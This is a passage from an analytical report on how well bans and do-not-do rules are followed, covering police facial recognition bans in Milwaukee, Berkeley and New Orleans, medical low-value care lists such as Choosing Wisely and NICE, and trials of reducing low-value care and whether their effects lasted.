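Milwaukee's police chief imposed the city's ban himself. On 5 February 2026, more than 60 residents attended a hearing about the department's plans, which included giving the company Biometrica 2.5 million jail and booking photos in exchange for access to facial recognition software. The next day, Chief Jeffrey Norman dropped the plan and banned everyone in the department from using facial recognition. His chief of staff said the technology was useful but that public trust mattered more, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition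 technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026).

The ban lasts until the department finishes writing a policy on facial recognition, a review trigger that Chief Norman largely controls. State law lets him set department policy, and the city council can change or reject it only with a two-thirds vote, according to FOX6's *MPD details facial recognition technology plans; concerns persist*. He could therefore end the ban more easily than San Francisco's police could end theirs.

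The department's poor records of earlier searches make the ban hard to check. The ACLU of Wisconsin waited five months and threatened to sue before the department said that it did not track facial recognition requests in individual investigations. The ACLU then asked about 16 cases that the police had cited in presentations to city commissions. In a handful of them, the police reports did not mention facial recognition. The department has a log, but it only goes back to 2024. An auditor could check that the entries stopped in February 2026, but not that officers had logged every search.

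The county sheriff has also decided not to use facial recognition (FOX6, *Milwaukee County Sheriff's Office won't use facial recognition tech*), so that office is a less likely source of searches for Milwaukee police. Prosecutors are still pursuing cases in which Milwaukee police used the technology before the ban, and Blake (2026) reports doubts about whether police and prosecutors always told the defence about its use (*Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*). Anyone who finds facial recognition in a new court file would have to check the date of the search before calling it a breach of the ban.

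### Looking for a ban that held

Police in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, may have complied with their city's ban. The text put to the city council in 2019, City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*, excused the city for receiving facial recognition results it had not requested. But staff had to destroy all copies promptly on discovery and could not use the information for any purpose. San Francisco's exception is looser because it requires only a log entry.

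Nobody appears to have published a check on whether Berkeley's police comply with the ban, and its strict wording is not evidence that they do. New Orleans appeared not to use facial recognition until a reporter and the ACLU obtained records. Anyone who relied on San Francisco's own statements in 2020 would probably have thought its ban was being followed. To show that Berkeley's police had complied, somebody would need to search their emails and the request logs of neighbouring agencies.

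| Place | Who had to comply | What the rule allowed | How breaches came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | City departments | Unrequested matches; unused features built into devices | A nonprofit's records request; a newspaper | Police admitted six breaches; a lawsuit |
| New Orleans, 2020 | City officials and agencies | Evidence from searches the city neither requested nor knew about | No breach documented before the 2022 change | Partial repeal after 19 months |
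| New Orleans, 2022 | City police | Searches of still images for 39 violent crimes | A newspaper; an internal review; a researcher's records requests | Police paused the alerts, but officers kept sending photos |
| Virginia, 2021 | Local and campus police | Uses that a state law authorised | No documented check | A 2022 law allowed listed uses |
| Milwaukee, 2026 | Members of the police department | Nothing, until the department has a policy | No documented check | Earlier searches remain in court cases |
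| Berkeley, 2019 | City departments | Unrequested matches, if staff destroyed them | No documented check | Unknown |

Known breaches are a poor basis for ranking these places. Cities that ban facial recognition often have active campaign groups that file records requests and lawsuits, so a ban can look worse simply because more of its breaches are found. The cities also started from different positions. San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition before the city banned it, while New Orleans detectives were still using it when their ban passed, and violent crime then rose there. Nobody knows how many searches either department would have run without a ban.

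### The argument over loosening bans

Police mostly defend facial recognition as a source of leads. Milwaukee's police union said the technology helps detectives identify violent offenders but does not justify an arrest without further investigation. In 2020, the New Orleans police superintendent compared it to publishing a suspect's photo, because members of the public can also identify the wrong person. His successor, Kirkpatrick, wants the city to run its own live system, with limits such as a ban on identifying people at protests.

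A legal system could be easier to supervise than favours from a neighbouring force or a private camera network, but legalising some searches will not bring the rest under supervision if the unofficial route is faster. New Orleans already had a legal route when officers began using Project NOLA. Investigators had complained that the legal route was slow and often produced no match, according to a 2023 audit that the Post describes.

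Civil liberties groups reply that officers treat matches as more than leads. Writing for EFF, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that officers routinely arrest the most likely match without investigating first. The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States linked to the technology. EFF also considers facial recognition too dangerous for police to use even if it were fully accurate. Better software might persuade a council to lift a ban it passed because of errors, but it would not address this objection.

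The evidence on benefits is also thin. Between October 2022 and May 2025, New Orleans' official searches helped with one case that led to an arrest. Project NOLA claimed that its cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests, but the city did not track those arrests, so nobody could check the figure or count the mistaken matches. Police need much the same records to show that the technology works as critics need to show that officers broke the rules.

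## Medical lists of care to avoid and why the care continues

Nobody could count the facial recognition searches that New Orleans police ran outside official channels. Medical care leaves better records, so researchers can see how often doctors continue to provide care that their own profession advises against. This advice is often published as a do-not-do list of practices that clinicians should avoid. In most large studies, the listed care continued at close to its old rate or fell no faster than it was already falling.

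### Who writes the lists

In a 2010 New England Journal of Medicine article, Howard Brody called on physician groups to identify the five most "egregious" causes of waste. According to *Communicating information about “what not to do” to consumers*, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) Foundation then supported some early "Top 5" lists. In 2012 it launched the Choosing Wisely campaign. The foundation's own history of the campaign, *Choosing Wisely®*, records that nine specialty societies began by listing 45 tests and treatments. By 2023, more than 80 societies had made over 700 recommendations, and the campaign had reached more than 30 countries.

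Each society decided how to choose its items, but every item had to be something its specialty controlled. A society of radiologists, for example, could not list operations for surgeons to give up. This rule made it clear who was responsible for each recommendation, but it was poorly suited to problems that several specialties share, such as the overuse of sedatives in older people.

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, went through its existing guidance and picked out practices that doctors should discontinue. *Trends in procedures for infertility and caesarean sections* (Chamberlain, Martin and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2012 NICE had 147 of these "recommendation reminders" from 34 guidelines and technology appraisals. They became the basis of its "do not do" database. For *Identifying and prioritizing lower value services from Dutch specialist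 guidelines*, researchers applied a similar method to Dutch guidelines, searching for NICE's key terms, such as "should not" and "discontinued", and some of their own, such as "omit".

A NICE item is based on a review of evidence, but the doctors who use the practice have not necessarily agreed to give it up. A Choosing Wisely item has at least the consent of the specialty's own society. That matters because doctors and patients can see a list imposed from above as rationing. *A methodological protocol for selecting and quantifying low-value prescribing practices* attributes this reaction to a lack of consultation.

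NICE did not record when it published each reminder, so Chamberlain and colleagues had to work from the dates of the original guidelines. Choosing Wisely ended in 2023, and the ABIM Foundation no longer maintains the lists or keeps them on its website. It encourages the societies to publish their own, but not all of them keep theirs up to date. The American Academy of Family Physicians no longer updates its recommendations (*American Family Physician and Choosing Wisely®*), while a society for long-term care doctors issued new ones in 2025 (*Authors Share Insights on Choosing Wisely 2025 Recommendations From PALTmed*, Caring for the Ages, 2025). A doctor may therefore have to ask the society that made a recommendation in 2013 whether it still stands.

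### What happened to the listed services

Alan Rosenberg and colleagues at the American health insurer Anthem published an early check of seven Choosing Wisely recommendations in 2015. They used two to three years of insurance claims covering about 25 million people, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Choosing Wisely in the real world* (2016). Two of the discouraged services became less common, two became more common, and the other three did not change significantly. Doctors still prescribed antibiotics for almost 84% of acute sinus infections, took chest X-rays before more than 90% of the operations where patients didn't need them, and ordered scans in more than half of the cases of uncomplicated back pain.

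The claims data ended in 2013, so the study tested the announcement more than the whole campaign. Aaron Carroll, a doctor, summarised the results in The Incidental Economist's *I don’t want to be right about Choosing Wisely* and thought that almost none of the changes were large enough to matter clinically. He had predicted this three years earlier, arguing that the recommendations were not news to doctors who followed the research.

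A later study allowed more time for an effect to appear. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* (Mafi, Reid and colleagues, 2021) examined 32 low-value services among 21 million people aged 65 or over in the part of Medicare, the US public insurance programme, that pays doctors for each service. The share who received at least one of these services fell from 36.3% in 2014 to 33.6% in 2018.

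| Discouraged service | Who received it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans for uncomplicated headache | Anthem members, to 2013 | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| Heart scans without a history of heart disease | Anthem members, to 2013 | 10.8% | 9.7% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers for people with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease | Anthem members, to 2013 | 14.4% | 16.2% |
| HPV tests for women under 30 | Anthem members, to 2013 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
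| Laboratory tests before low-risk surgery | Medicare, 2014 and 2018 | 213.8 per 1,000 people | 166.2 per 1,000 |
| Opioids for acute back pain | Medicare, 2014 and 2018 | 154.4 per 1,000 | 182.1 per 1,000 |
| Antibiotics for colds and similar infections | Medicare, 2014 and 2018 | 75.0 per 1,000 | 82.0 per 1,000 |
| Screening for vitamin D deficiency | Medicare, 2014 and 2018 | 26.7 per 1,000 | 18.6 per 1,000 |

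The Medicare total fell by about 7%, from 678 uses per 1,000 people to 633. Laboratory tests before surgery accounted for slightly more than the whole drop, so the other 31 services combined did not decline. Some rates moved in both directions. Yearly heart tests for people without symptoms or risk factors fell from 25.5 per 1,000 in 2014 to 13.6 in 2016, then rose to 19.9 by 2018. A study ending in 2016 would have shown a drop of nearly half. Part of the fall and rise may be an artefact, because the United States changed its diagnosis codes in October 2015, and whether a test counts as needless depends on the patient's diagnosis.

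NICE's advice was no more effective. Chamberlain and colleagues looked at three procedures that it had advised against in 2004: planned caesareans for women with hepatitis B or C, biopsies of the womb lining to investigate infertility, and surgery on enlarged veins in the scrotum to treat male infertility. Between 1998 and 2010, the rate of planned caesareans among women with hepatitis rose by 4.9% a year. Some of these women will have needed one for another reason, such as a breech baby, but the rate rose more slowly among women without hepatitis. The number of vein operations hardly changed, from 49 in the first year to 48 in the last.

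Among women under 40, the number of biopsies per infertility admission rose, and it rose fastest after 2007. The total number of biopsies fell from 2,859 a year at the start to 2,162 by the end, but hospitals were also admitting far fewer of these women for infertility, so the lower total is not good evidence of compliance.

England tried again in 2019 with a shorter list and more pressure. Its Evidence-Based Interventions programme named 17 operations and injections. It asked hospitals to reduce four of them to "near zero" and to offer the other 13 only to patients who met set criteria. The programme gave each local health budget holder its own reduction target and published progress on an online dashboard. It also recommended paying hospitals nothing for the four and requiring prior approval for the 13.

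Glynn, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Did the evidence-based intervention (EBI) programme reduce inappropriate procedures*, compared the 11 months after the programme's launch with the trend over the previous two years and found no significant change in the trend for any of the 17 procedures. The rate for the four procedures that hospitals were meant to stop did fall, from 43 per 100,000 people in 2017/18 to 32 the following year and 23 in the 11 months after the launch. But most of the 17 procedures had been declining for years, and continued to decline at much the same pace. The researchers had to end their analysis before the pandemic disrupted surgery in March 2020, so they could have missed a slower effect, especially on patients already on waiting lists.

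Glynn and colleagues also checked whether surgeons were doing the same operations under other diagnoses. The list included a knee operation when it was done for arthritis, but not when it was done for a different knee problem. For three of the procedures, operations under other diagnoses became more common than the earlier trend predicted, and for snoring surgery they became less common. The researchers saw little evidence of displacement overall. Still, anyone checking a refusal that depends on the stated purpose should also check whether the same task is being done under related purposes.

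Later assessments are similar. Levinson and Leis (2022), in *Improving healthcare value*, reviewed Choosing Wisely's first decade and found modest successes, typically at single sites and with tests or treatments that were relatively easy to eliminate. *Reducing unwarranted variation in low-value health care in Norway* (2026) describes a national programme based on the premise that advice had done little to change how often doctors used low-value procedures. Programmes that do more than give advice have done better in randomised trials, though most of the trials were short.

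### Blood sugar in intensive care

All these studies are limited because nobody knows how quickly doctors would have changed their behaviour for any reason. Tight blood sugar control allows a comparison, because the same hospitals received evidence for it and later evidence against it.

In 2001, researchers in Leuven, Belgium, reported that fewer surgical intensive care patients died when staff kept their blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organisations pushed hard for hospitals to adopt the practice, even for patients unlike those in the trial. The Leuven team could not repeat the result in its own medical intensive care unit. In 2009, a larger trial called NICE-SUGAR (unrelated to NICE, the English guideline body) found that tight control increased deaths within 90 days and caused more cases of dangerously low blood sugar.

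Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, followed 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of admissions had blood sugar in the tight range. For more than seven years afterwards, that share grew slowly, by 1.7% of its value each quarter, a pace that would have brought it to between 25% and 30% by 2009. It did not fall in the nearly four years after the NICE-SUGAR trial found harm.

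The measure was indirect, however, because Niven and colleagues used each patient's most extreme blood sugar reading on the first day, which showed the result of treatment rather than the instructions staff were following. Some patients will have been in the range without any effort, as the 17.2% suggests. The share of patients with low blood sugar did fall immediately after NICE-SUGAR, by 22.4% of its previous level. Perhaps staff became more careful with insulin without formally abandoning the target. Their conclusion that there was "little to no deadoption" is probably right about the overall pattern, but it may understate how much doctors and nurses responded to the danger.

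Tight control was also a lot of work. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* quotes an intensive care director at the University of California, San Francisco, who found that each blood sugar check took a nurse seven minutes. The practice may have continued because it had become a measure of quality, which gave hospitals a reason to keep it and to check that staff complied. Convenience can hardly explain it, since stopping would have made the job easier.

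### A test that doctors stopped ordering

Doctors can give up a practice quickly in the right conditions. Levinson and Leis report that when insurance stopped covering vitamin D tests, orders soon fell by more than 90%. In Medicare, where the test was on the list of low-value services but doctors could still order it, screening fell by about 30% in four years. The two populations differ, so the gap between those figures is only a rough guide to how much the change in coverage added to the decline.

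Smaller obstacles can also reduce testing. *Effectiveness of professional and patient-oriented strategies* cites studies in which vitamin D requests fell by 36% after a redesign of the electronic form, by 67% with software that advised doctors as they ordered, and by 92% when doctors had to state a reason for the test. The 92% and Levinson and Leis's figure may describe the same programme. If so, it is hard to separate the effect of losing insurance cover from the effect of having to give a reason.

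Unlike the blood sugar trial, these changes affected doctors at the moment they placed an order, so nobody had to remember a recommendation or agree with it. Vitamin D testing was also an unusually easy target, because healthy adults seldom need the test and a laboratory can decline to run it. Intensive care staff cannot stop managing blood sugar. They had to move from a strict target to a looser one, and hospitals had no single order to block. Levinson and Leis make the same point more generally, writing that most tests and treatments have too many legitimate uses for an insurer to stop paying for them altogether.

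A large fall in testing also doesn't prove that doctors stopped the right tests. If they had cut only the needless ones, a higher proportion of the remaining tests should have found deficiencies. In the study that cites these figures, which covered an effort to reduce vitamin tests in general practice, that proportion stayed the same, so many of the remaining tests were probably needless too.

### Why low-value care persists

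People who run these projects most readily explain the continued care as habit. *Understanding low-value care and associated de-implementation processes* (Parker, Kastner and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 people who had worked on Choosing Wisely projects in Canada, nearly all in hospitals. They described colleagues who had practised in a certain way for years and became defensive when someone questioned it. This account comes from people who were trying to end a practice, and the doctors who resisted them might have described the habit as experience or caution.

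In *Empirical and conceptual investigation of de-implementation of low-value care*, Hasson, Nilsen and colleagues (2018) use theory to explain habit. They point out that clinicians do hundreds of tasks a day, many without conscious thought. The workplace has many cues for the old behaviour and few or none for the new one. Telling doctors that a test is useless makes them aware of the habit but leaves the cues in place. This explanation fits the blood sugar case well, but so would disagreement with the trial, and none of these studies measured habit directly.

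Parker and colleagues describe one case with firmer support, in which a hospital investigated why so many patients received two units of blood when one would do. Most of the double orders were standing orders that a doctor had entered when the patient was admitted and nobody had reviewed since. Other teams also traced low-value care to an old order set, a standard bundle of orders that a doctor can approve in one step. Here the cause was visible in the ordering system, and nobody was deciding to continue the practice. Interviewees thought that changes to such systems had more lasting effects than education, though an order set can also keep a practice going long after the reasons for it have gone.

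Doctors also fear leaving something out. Hasson and colleagues cite an American survey in which 72% of physicians admitted to ordering an unnecessary test or procedure at least once a week. More than half said they would order a test they knew was unnecessary if a patient asked for it, mainly because they feared a malpractice claim or a missed diagnosis. The doctors' own accounts are better evidence of motive than a colleague's opinion, but a survey cannot measure how many fewer tests they would order without that fear. Some of Parker and colleagues' interviewees described a different pressure, the wish to impress colleagues by being thorough.

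Patient demand seems to matter more for some services than others. Parker and colleagues found that patients had little influence on 12 of the 17 practices in their sample, such as duplicate laboratory tests and urinary catheters left in place. Intensive care patients do not ask for tighter blood sugar control either, but patients do ask for antibiotics for colds. In Medicare, this use of antibiotics became more common, while laboratory tests before surgery, which few patients request, fell by more than a fifth. This is consistent with demand making a practice harder to stop, though the two services differ in many other ways.

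Of the explanations for why low-value care continues, payment has the strongest measured support on the effect of insurance coverage, but weak support on doctors' financial motives. The vitamin D case suggests that doctors order much less of a test once insurance stops covering it. It does not show that they ordered it for the money, and Hasson and colleagues write only that paying for each service may encourage low-value care. England's programme recommended withdrawing payment for four procedures, with no visible effect on their trends, but Glynn and colleagues counted operations and did not check whether budget holders had stopped paying.

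*Determinants of the de-implementation of low-value care* (Parsons Leigh, Sypes and colleagues, 2022) is the most ambitious attempt to list the explanations. It sorts 437 statements about barriers, collected from 172 articles, into 29 kinds. Of these statements, 90 concerned a lack of credible evidence that a practice was low-value, 43 concerned clinicians' norms and resistance to change, and 28 concerned patients' demands. The counts show how often authors mentioned each barrier, not how much care it explains, and more than half of the articles were editorials, news items, reviews or other work without original data. The most frequently mentioned explanation also fits the blood sugar case poorly, since a large trial that found extra deaths ought to count as credible evidence.

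Parsons Leigh and colleagues then interviewed 17 intensive care doctors, nurses and managers in Alberta, who mentioned 23 of the 29 barriers. The researchers took this as support for their list, and it is some support, but they had coded the interviews with categories from the articles, which makes agreement more likely. The staff did not mention unclear goals, short appointments or the reaction of insurance companies. Short appointments matter little in intensive care, and Canadian hospital staff deal with private insurers less than American staff do, so these omissions are weak evidence about clinics in the United States.

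The people running the Canadian projects often knew how many tests their hospital performed but not how many were inappropriate, so they could not set a target or tell when they had finished. Responsibility can also be unclear, because stopping a practice may need decisions by a department, a hospital and a national body. Hasson and colleagues cite British research that found these decisions often lacked a clear structure or a way to monitor the result. Both explanations for why the care continues rest so far on reports from staff and managers, and nobody appears to have compared similar hospitals with and without a named person in charge.

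The choice of targets is easier to check. Levinson and Leis write that the societies' lists emphasised "easy wins" and left out the largest sources of waste, most of which are mixed up with care that patients need. Glynn and colleagues' figures support a similar point for England, where most of the 17 procedures were already in decline before they were listed. This explains why lists achieve little rather than why doctors provide low-value care. Glynn and colleagues propose that health services merely monitor procedures that are already disappearing and save their effort for others. The Norwegian programme chose its first targets partly for their cost, their risk to patients, and how much their use varied from place to place.

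## Trials of reducing low-value care and what happened afterwards

A do-not-do list leaves doctors to change their own habits. Some health services have gone further, for example by sending doctors their prescribing figures every month or by changing the form they use to order a test. Randomised trials show that programmes like these usually reduce low-value care while they run. Few researchers have checked whether the reduction lasted. Those who did found anything from an almost complete relapse to an improvement still present five years later.

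### What the trials tested

*What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?* (Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 121 randomised trials published between 1990 and November 2019. Most concerned medicines, including 47 on antibiotics. Of the 109 trials that compared a programme with usual care, 75 (69%) reported a statistically significant reduction in low-value care.

Heus and colleagues measured each effect by comparing percentage changes. If needless scans fell by 22% in clinics with a programme and by 5% in clinics without one, the effect was 17%. The median effect across the 73 trials with usable figures was also 17%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 7% to 42%. A typical programme therefore left most of the targeted care in place. But many trials counted every prescription or test, including those that patients needed. In the 25 trials that counted only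 inappropriate care, the median effect was 46%.

Most programmes combined several measures, so the review could not isolate the effect of any one. It could only compare trials that included a given measure with trials that did not.

| Measure | Trials that included it | Median effect with it | Median effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 57 | 17% | 18% |
| Audit and feedback (showing clinicians their own figures) | 46 | 20% | 14% |
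| Reminders, including software prompts | 15 | 13% | 18% |
| Measures aimed at patients | 15 | 28% | 17% |
| Organisational changes | 17 | 9% | 20% |
| Financial measures | 2 | 7% | 20% |

These differences are small compared with the spread of results, and the trials dealt with different practices in different places, so comparing them can mislead. For example, the median effect was 36% in five trials that changed only how care was organised, but 8% in eight that also targeted clinicians. Teaching doctors is unlikely to undo the benefit of a better order form. More probably, the combined programmes took on harder problems, or there were too few trials to tell. The organisational category also mixes order forms with new staff roles and multidisciplinary teams, so it provides little evidence about built-in barriers.

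Trials that compared two programmes directly are fairer, and in those trials the programme with more parts generally had a larger effect. But designing a programme around known local obstacles made no visible difference. The median effect was 15% for programmes designed that way and 21% for the rest.

*Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices*, a 2024 overview of 46 systematic reviews by Christina Kien and co-authors, is more favourable to organisational change. It found that changes to infrastructure and workflow consistently reduced low-value care, as did adapting a programme to its setting and building relationships among the people involved. Results were better for antibiotics and opioids than for laboratory tests and scans, where the reductions were not always significant.

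Where a review had not combined its studies statistically, "consistently" means that more than 75% of them found a significant reduction, which the overview classed as a positive result. This shows how often a strategy worked, but not how large the reductions were or how long they lasted.

### What happened when the programmes ended

Only 12 of the 121 trials checked whether the effect lasted, 2 to 12 months after the first measurement that followed the programme. Nine of these compared the programme with usual care, and the benefit persisted in four of the nine. Doctors in the other five may not have relapsed, since a small trial can miss a modest effect, but four positive results are weak evidence that improvements will last.

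One of the clearest relapses followed an 18-month trial in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All 248 clinicians received education, and each worked with none, one, two or all three measures against needless antibiotics: software that suggested other treatments, a prompt for a written justification that would appear in the patient's record, and emails comparing the clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers. Linder and colleagues then studied prescribing in the year after the measures stopped, and Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the rates.

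| Group | Inappropriate prescribing when the measures stopped | 12 months later | Gap below the control group, then and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points, then 3.0 |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points, then 1.6 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points, then 5.5 |

A year after the interventions ended, clinicians who had received emails comparing them with their peers still prescribed significantly fewer unnecessary antibiotics than the control group, but those who had been prompted to justify their prescriptions did not. The prompt had worked slightly better while it was running. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the prompt than in the control group, and by 5.2 points more with peer comparison. Perhaps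 the emails changed what doctors thought was normal, while the prompt only made each unnecessary prescription more trouble to write. The trial did not test that explanation, and all the clinicians were volunteers.

Inappropriate prescribing in the control group fell by 11 points during the trial, which AAFP attributes to doctors knowing that researchers were watching. But the rate kept falling after the trial ended, so observation was probably not the whole explanation. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited their programme with all of that improvement.

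Other antibiotic programmes also lost part of their effect. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* describes primary care clinicians who received monthly feedback. They prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for these illnesses before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months afterwards, so about half of the reduction disappeared.

*Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) followed 14 small hospitals in rural China after a trial of a programme that combined guidelines, training and monthly reviews of prescriptions. In the seven hospitals that took part in the programme, the share of prescriptions for children's colds and similar infections that included an antibiotic fell from 84% to 37% within six months, but had risen to 54% a year after the research team withdrew.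 In the other seven, it stayed between 75% and 77%.

Wei and colleagues called the reduction sustained because the later rise in prescribing was not statistically significant. Their adjusted estimate was a rise of 13 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 7 to a rise of 33. Much of the benefit clearly survived, but the size of the relapse is uncertain. The hospitals had made prescription reviews part of their routine meetings, so the follow-up only partly tested what happens when a programme stops. It covered only one of the trial's two counties, the one with electronic records, where the programme had cut prescribing by 49 points, compared with 29 across the whole trial.

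Perez, Loza-Zamora and colleagues (2026) report on three urgent care centres in an American health system that stopped sending feedback to clinicians and later restarted. Their abstract is titled *Economic Burden of Unnecessary Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing in Tennessee, 2022*, which does not match its contents. Inappropriate prescribing averaged 41.7% before the feedback began and 32.3% while it continued. It was 32.6% in the 17 months after the feedback stopped and 24.4% after it resumed.

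Perez and colleagues say prescribing increased when the feedback stopped, but the average rose by only 0.3 points, which is too small to call a relapse. They also call the later reduction non-significant. The study had no comparison centres, so a general decline in prescribing could have produced much the same figures. Their advice to repeat such programmes is reasonable, but these data support it only weakly.

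The best result after a randomised trial comes from care for infants with bronchiolitis, a viral chest infection. Guidelines in Australia and New Zealand advise against chest X-rays, antibiotics and three other drugs for these infants. In 2017, 13 hospitals ran a programme of training, local leaders and monthly audits for one winter season, while 13 others received only the guideline. At the end, 85.1% of infants in the programme hospitals received none of the five interventions, compared with about 73% in the other hospitals.

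*Sustainability of the de-implementation of low-value care in infants with bronchiolitis* (Ramsden, Babl and colleagues, 2026) followed up 11 of the programme hospitals two years after the trial, when 80.9% of infants were still receiving none of the treatments. The researchers had decided beforehand that a fall of less than 7% would count as a lasting improvement. They estimated a fall of 3.9 points, although the data did not rule out a fall of 8.6. By then they had also given the training materials to the control hospitals, so they could compare the programme hospitals only with their own earlier results.

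A programme can also succeed by slowing an increase in low-value care. *Sustainability of healthcare professionals' adherence to clinical practice guidelines in primary care* describes a trial of audit and feedback after which inappropriate testing and prescribing had risen by 20% among doctors in the programme and by 66% in the control group. Anyone who looked only at the doctors in the programme would have concluded that it had failed.

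### Catheters in five Dutch hospitals

The longest follow-up concerns catheters. Nurses and doctors often leave a catheter in a patient's vein after the patient no longer needs it, which can cause an infection. In 2017, seven Dutch hospitals tried to reduce this with audits, teaching, competitive feedback, posters and a local champion (a colleague who promotes the change on the ward). *Five-year sustainability of a de-implementation strategy to reduce inappropriate use of catheters* (van Horrik, Verkerk and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 follow-up at five of the hospitals.

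Before the programme, 22.0% of patients with an intravenous line had no good medical reason for it (282 of 1,284). Five years later the figure was 13.8% (154 of 1,113). These percentages are a safer guide to the change than the paper's odds ratio of 0.76, because its own counts give about 0.57, a larger improvement. The printed ratio is the square root of the one from the counts, and the paper's other two unadjusted ratios differ from their counts in the same way. That would happen if the analysis had coded the two periods as two steps apart instead of one.

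The share of urinary catheters that were inappropriate did not improve, at 32.1% before the programme and 36.4% five years later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospitals were using fewer urinary catheters, with 243 in the earlier sample and 151 in the later one from a similar number of patients screened, so the number of inappropriate ones fell. But the later study required written consent, which excluded some patients and could account for part of the drop.

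A supporting check gives another reason for caution about the lines in veins. Van Horrik and colleagues ran an interrupted time-series analysis, which tests whether the later months fall below the trend predicted from the earlier ones. It found no significant lasting reduction. The estimated drop was 1.8 percentage points, with a range from a drop of 11.8 to a rise of 8.1. They attributed this to small monthly samples and one unusually bad month, which is plausible because a range that wide is compatible with both a large benefit and none.

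The simple comparison had far more patients in each group and could detect a smaller change, but it could not show the cause. There were no control hospitals, and in the meantime the Dutch government had funded two national programmes against low-value care that also covered catheters. Only one of the five hospitals actively took part in the catheter network. We can be fairly confident that these hospitals had fewer needless lines five years later, but less confident that the 2017 programme was the reason.

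The results for each hospital are the most surprising part of the study.

| Hospital | Inappropriate lines before | Just after the programme | Five years later | What the hospital had kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1% | 13.5% | 13.0% | The local champion; it had also begun training nurses to insert lines |
| 2 | 25.9% | 14.4% | 13.4% | Nothing |
| 3 | 25.0% | 14.1% | 21.9% | Everything, with two additions |
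| 4 | 22.7% | 16.0% | 11.3% | Posters and protocols, with two additions |
| 5 | 18.4% | 15.0% | 9.0% | Everything |

Hospital 3 lost most of its improvement even though it kept its programme and had a team to run it, so a hospital can go on running a programme after it has stopped working. Hospital 2 dropped its whole programme and kept all of its improvement. But hospital 5 kept its whole programme and did best, and five hospitals are too few to prove that keeping a programme makes no difference.

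Interviews with 18 staff suggest how this can happen. Some said colleagues did not know who the champion was, or that wards did nothing with the feedback. Respondents from four hospitals thought people who went through the original programme had permanently changed how they worked, and that new employees were the ones who needed it. If so, the improvement may fade as staff leave, perhaps at different speeds in different hospitals.

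The bronchiolitis researchers had planned for this problem. In the protocol for their follow-up, *Sustainability of evidence-based practices in the management of infants with bronchiolitis*, Ramsden, Babl and colleagues (2022) distinguished between whether the benefits continue and whether the programme does, and planned to measure both. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *What happens to a pragmatic trial intervention after the study ends?* similarly concludes from six American trials that health systems may keep an ineffective programme that has other benefits, real or perceived, and drop an effective one that takes too many resources.

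### Barriers built into the ordering system

A built-in barrier stops an unwanted practice without relying on anyone's memory or goodwill. For example, a hospital might take a test off its standard order form, or require doctors to give a reason before the laboratory will run it. The vitamin D studies suggested that such changes can cut testing by a third to more than nine-tenths.

Education alone usually achieves less. *Impact of an Educational Intervention on Adherence to Minimum Laboratory Re-testing Intervals* reports that a short course for junior doctors raised the share of tests ordered at the recommended intervals from 58.9% to 65.9%. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* describes a hospital that used talks, emails and notices to discourage two thyroid tests. Median weekly orders fell from 90 to 78 for the first test and from 39 to 34 for the second, but neither change was significant.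 The hospital then changed the ordering process so that the laboratory added the first test automatically when an initial screening test was abnormal, and doctors could get the second only by giving a clinical justification.

The effects of teaching can last in some settings. *The sustainable impact of an educational approach* (Clouzeau, Caujolle and colleagues, 2019) reports lasting improvement in how a French intensive care unit ordered laboratory tests. It may help that intensive care units are small and the same people work closely together.

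Few studies directly compare how long the effects of education and built-in barriers last. *Standardized Respiratory Weaning Protocol to Improve Bronchiolitis Length of Stay and Costs* describes a project to take children off high-flow oxygen sooner. The first two rounds, which included education, had limited impact. The larger gains came when staff built the protocol into the electronic health record, which the paper argues is a better way to sustain a change. But each round added to the earlier ones, so the project cannot show what the record system would have achieved alone or whether its effect will last longer.

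The Eliminating Monitor Overuse trial addresses the question more directly. It aims to reduce continuous oxygen monitoring of children with bronchiolitis who no longer need extra oxygen, because this monitoring sets off many false alarms and does not improve their care. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which led the trial, researchers measured overuse in the first winter and introduced education and feedback at every hospital in the second. Half of the hospitals also got a prompt in the electronic record. In the third winter, the education and feedback stopped but the prompt stayed on. Comparing the two groups that winter should show how much the prompt adds after the education and feedback end.

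Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists 13 February 2026 as the date the results were posted but gives no figures. Kern-Goldberger, Faerber and colleagues (2026) report in *Association between clinician team structure and continuous pulse oximetry overuse* that 27 of the 36 participating hospitals already had some software support for these decisions before the trial began. If many hospitals in the education group already had their own prompt, the trial could understate the benefit of adding one.

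Kern-Goldberger and colleagues also found that needless monitoring was about 5 percentage points more common when senior doctors cared for a child directly than when junior doctors did. They had expected the opposite. One explanation they offer is that junior doctors have less entrenched habits. That fits the idea that people find it easier to avoid a practice if they haven't spent years doing it, though junior and senior doctors also work differently with nurses.

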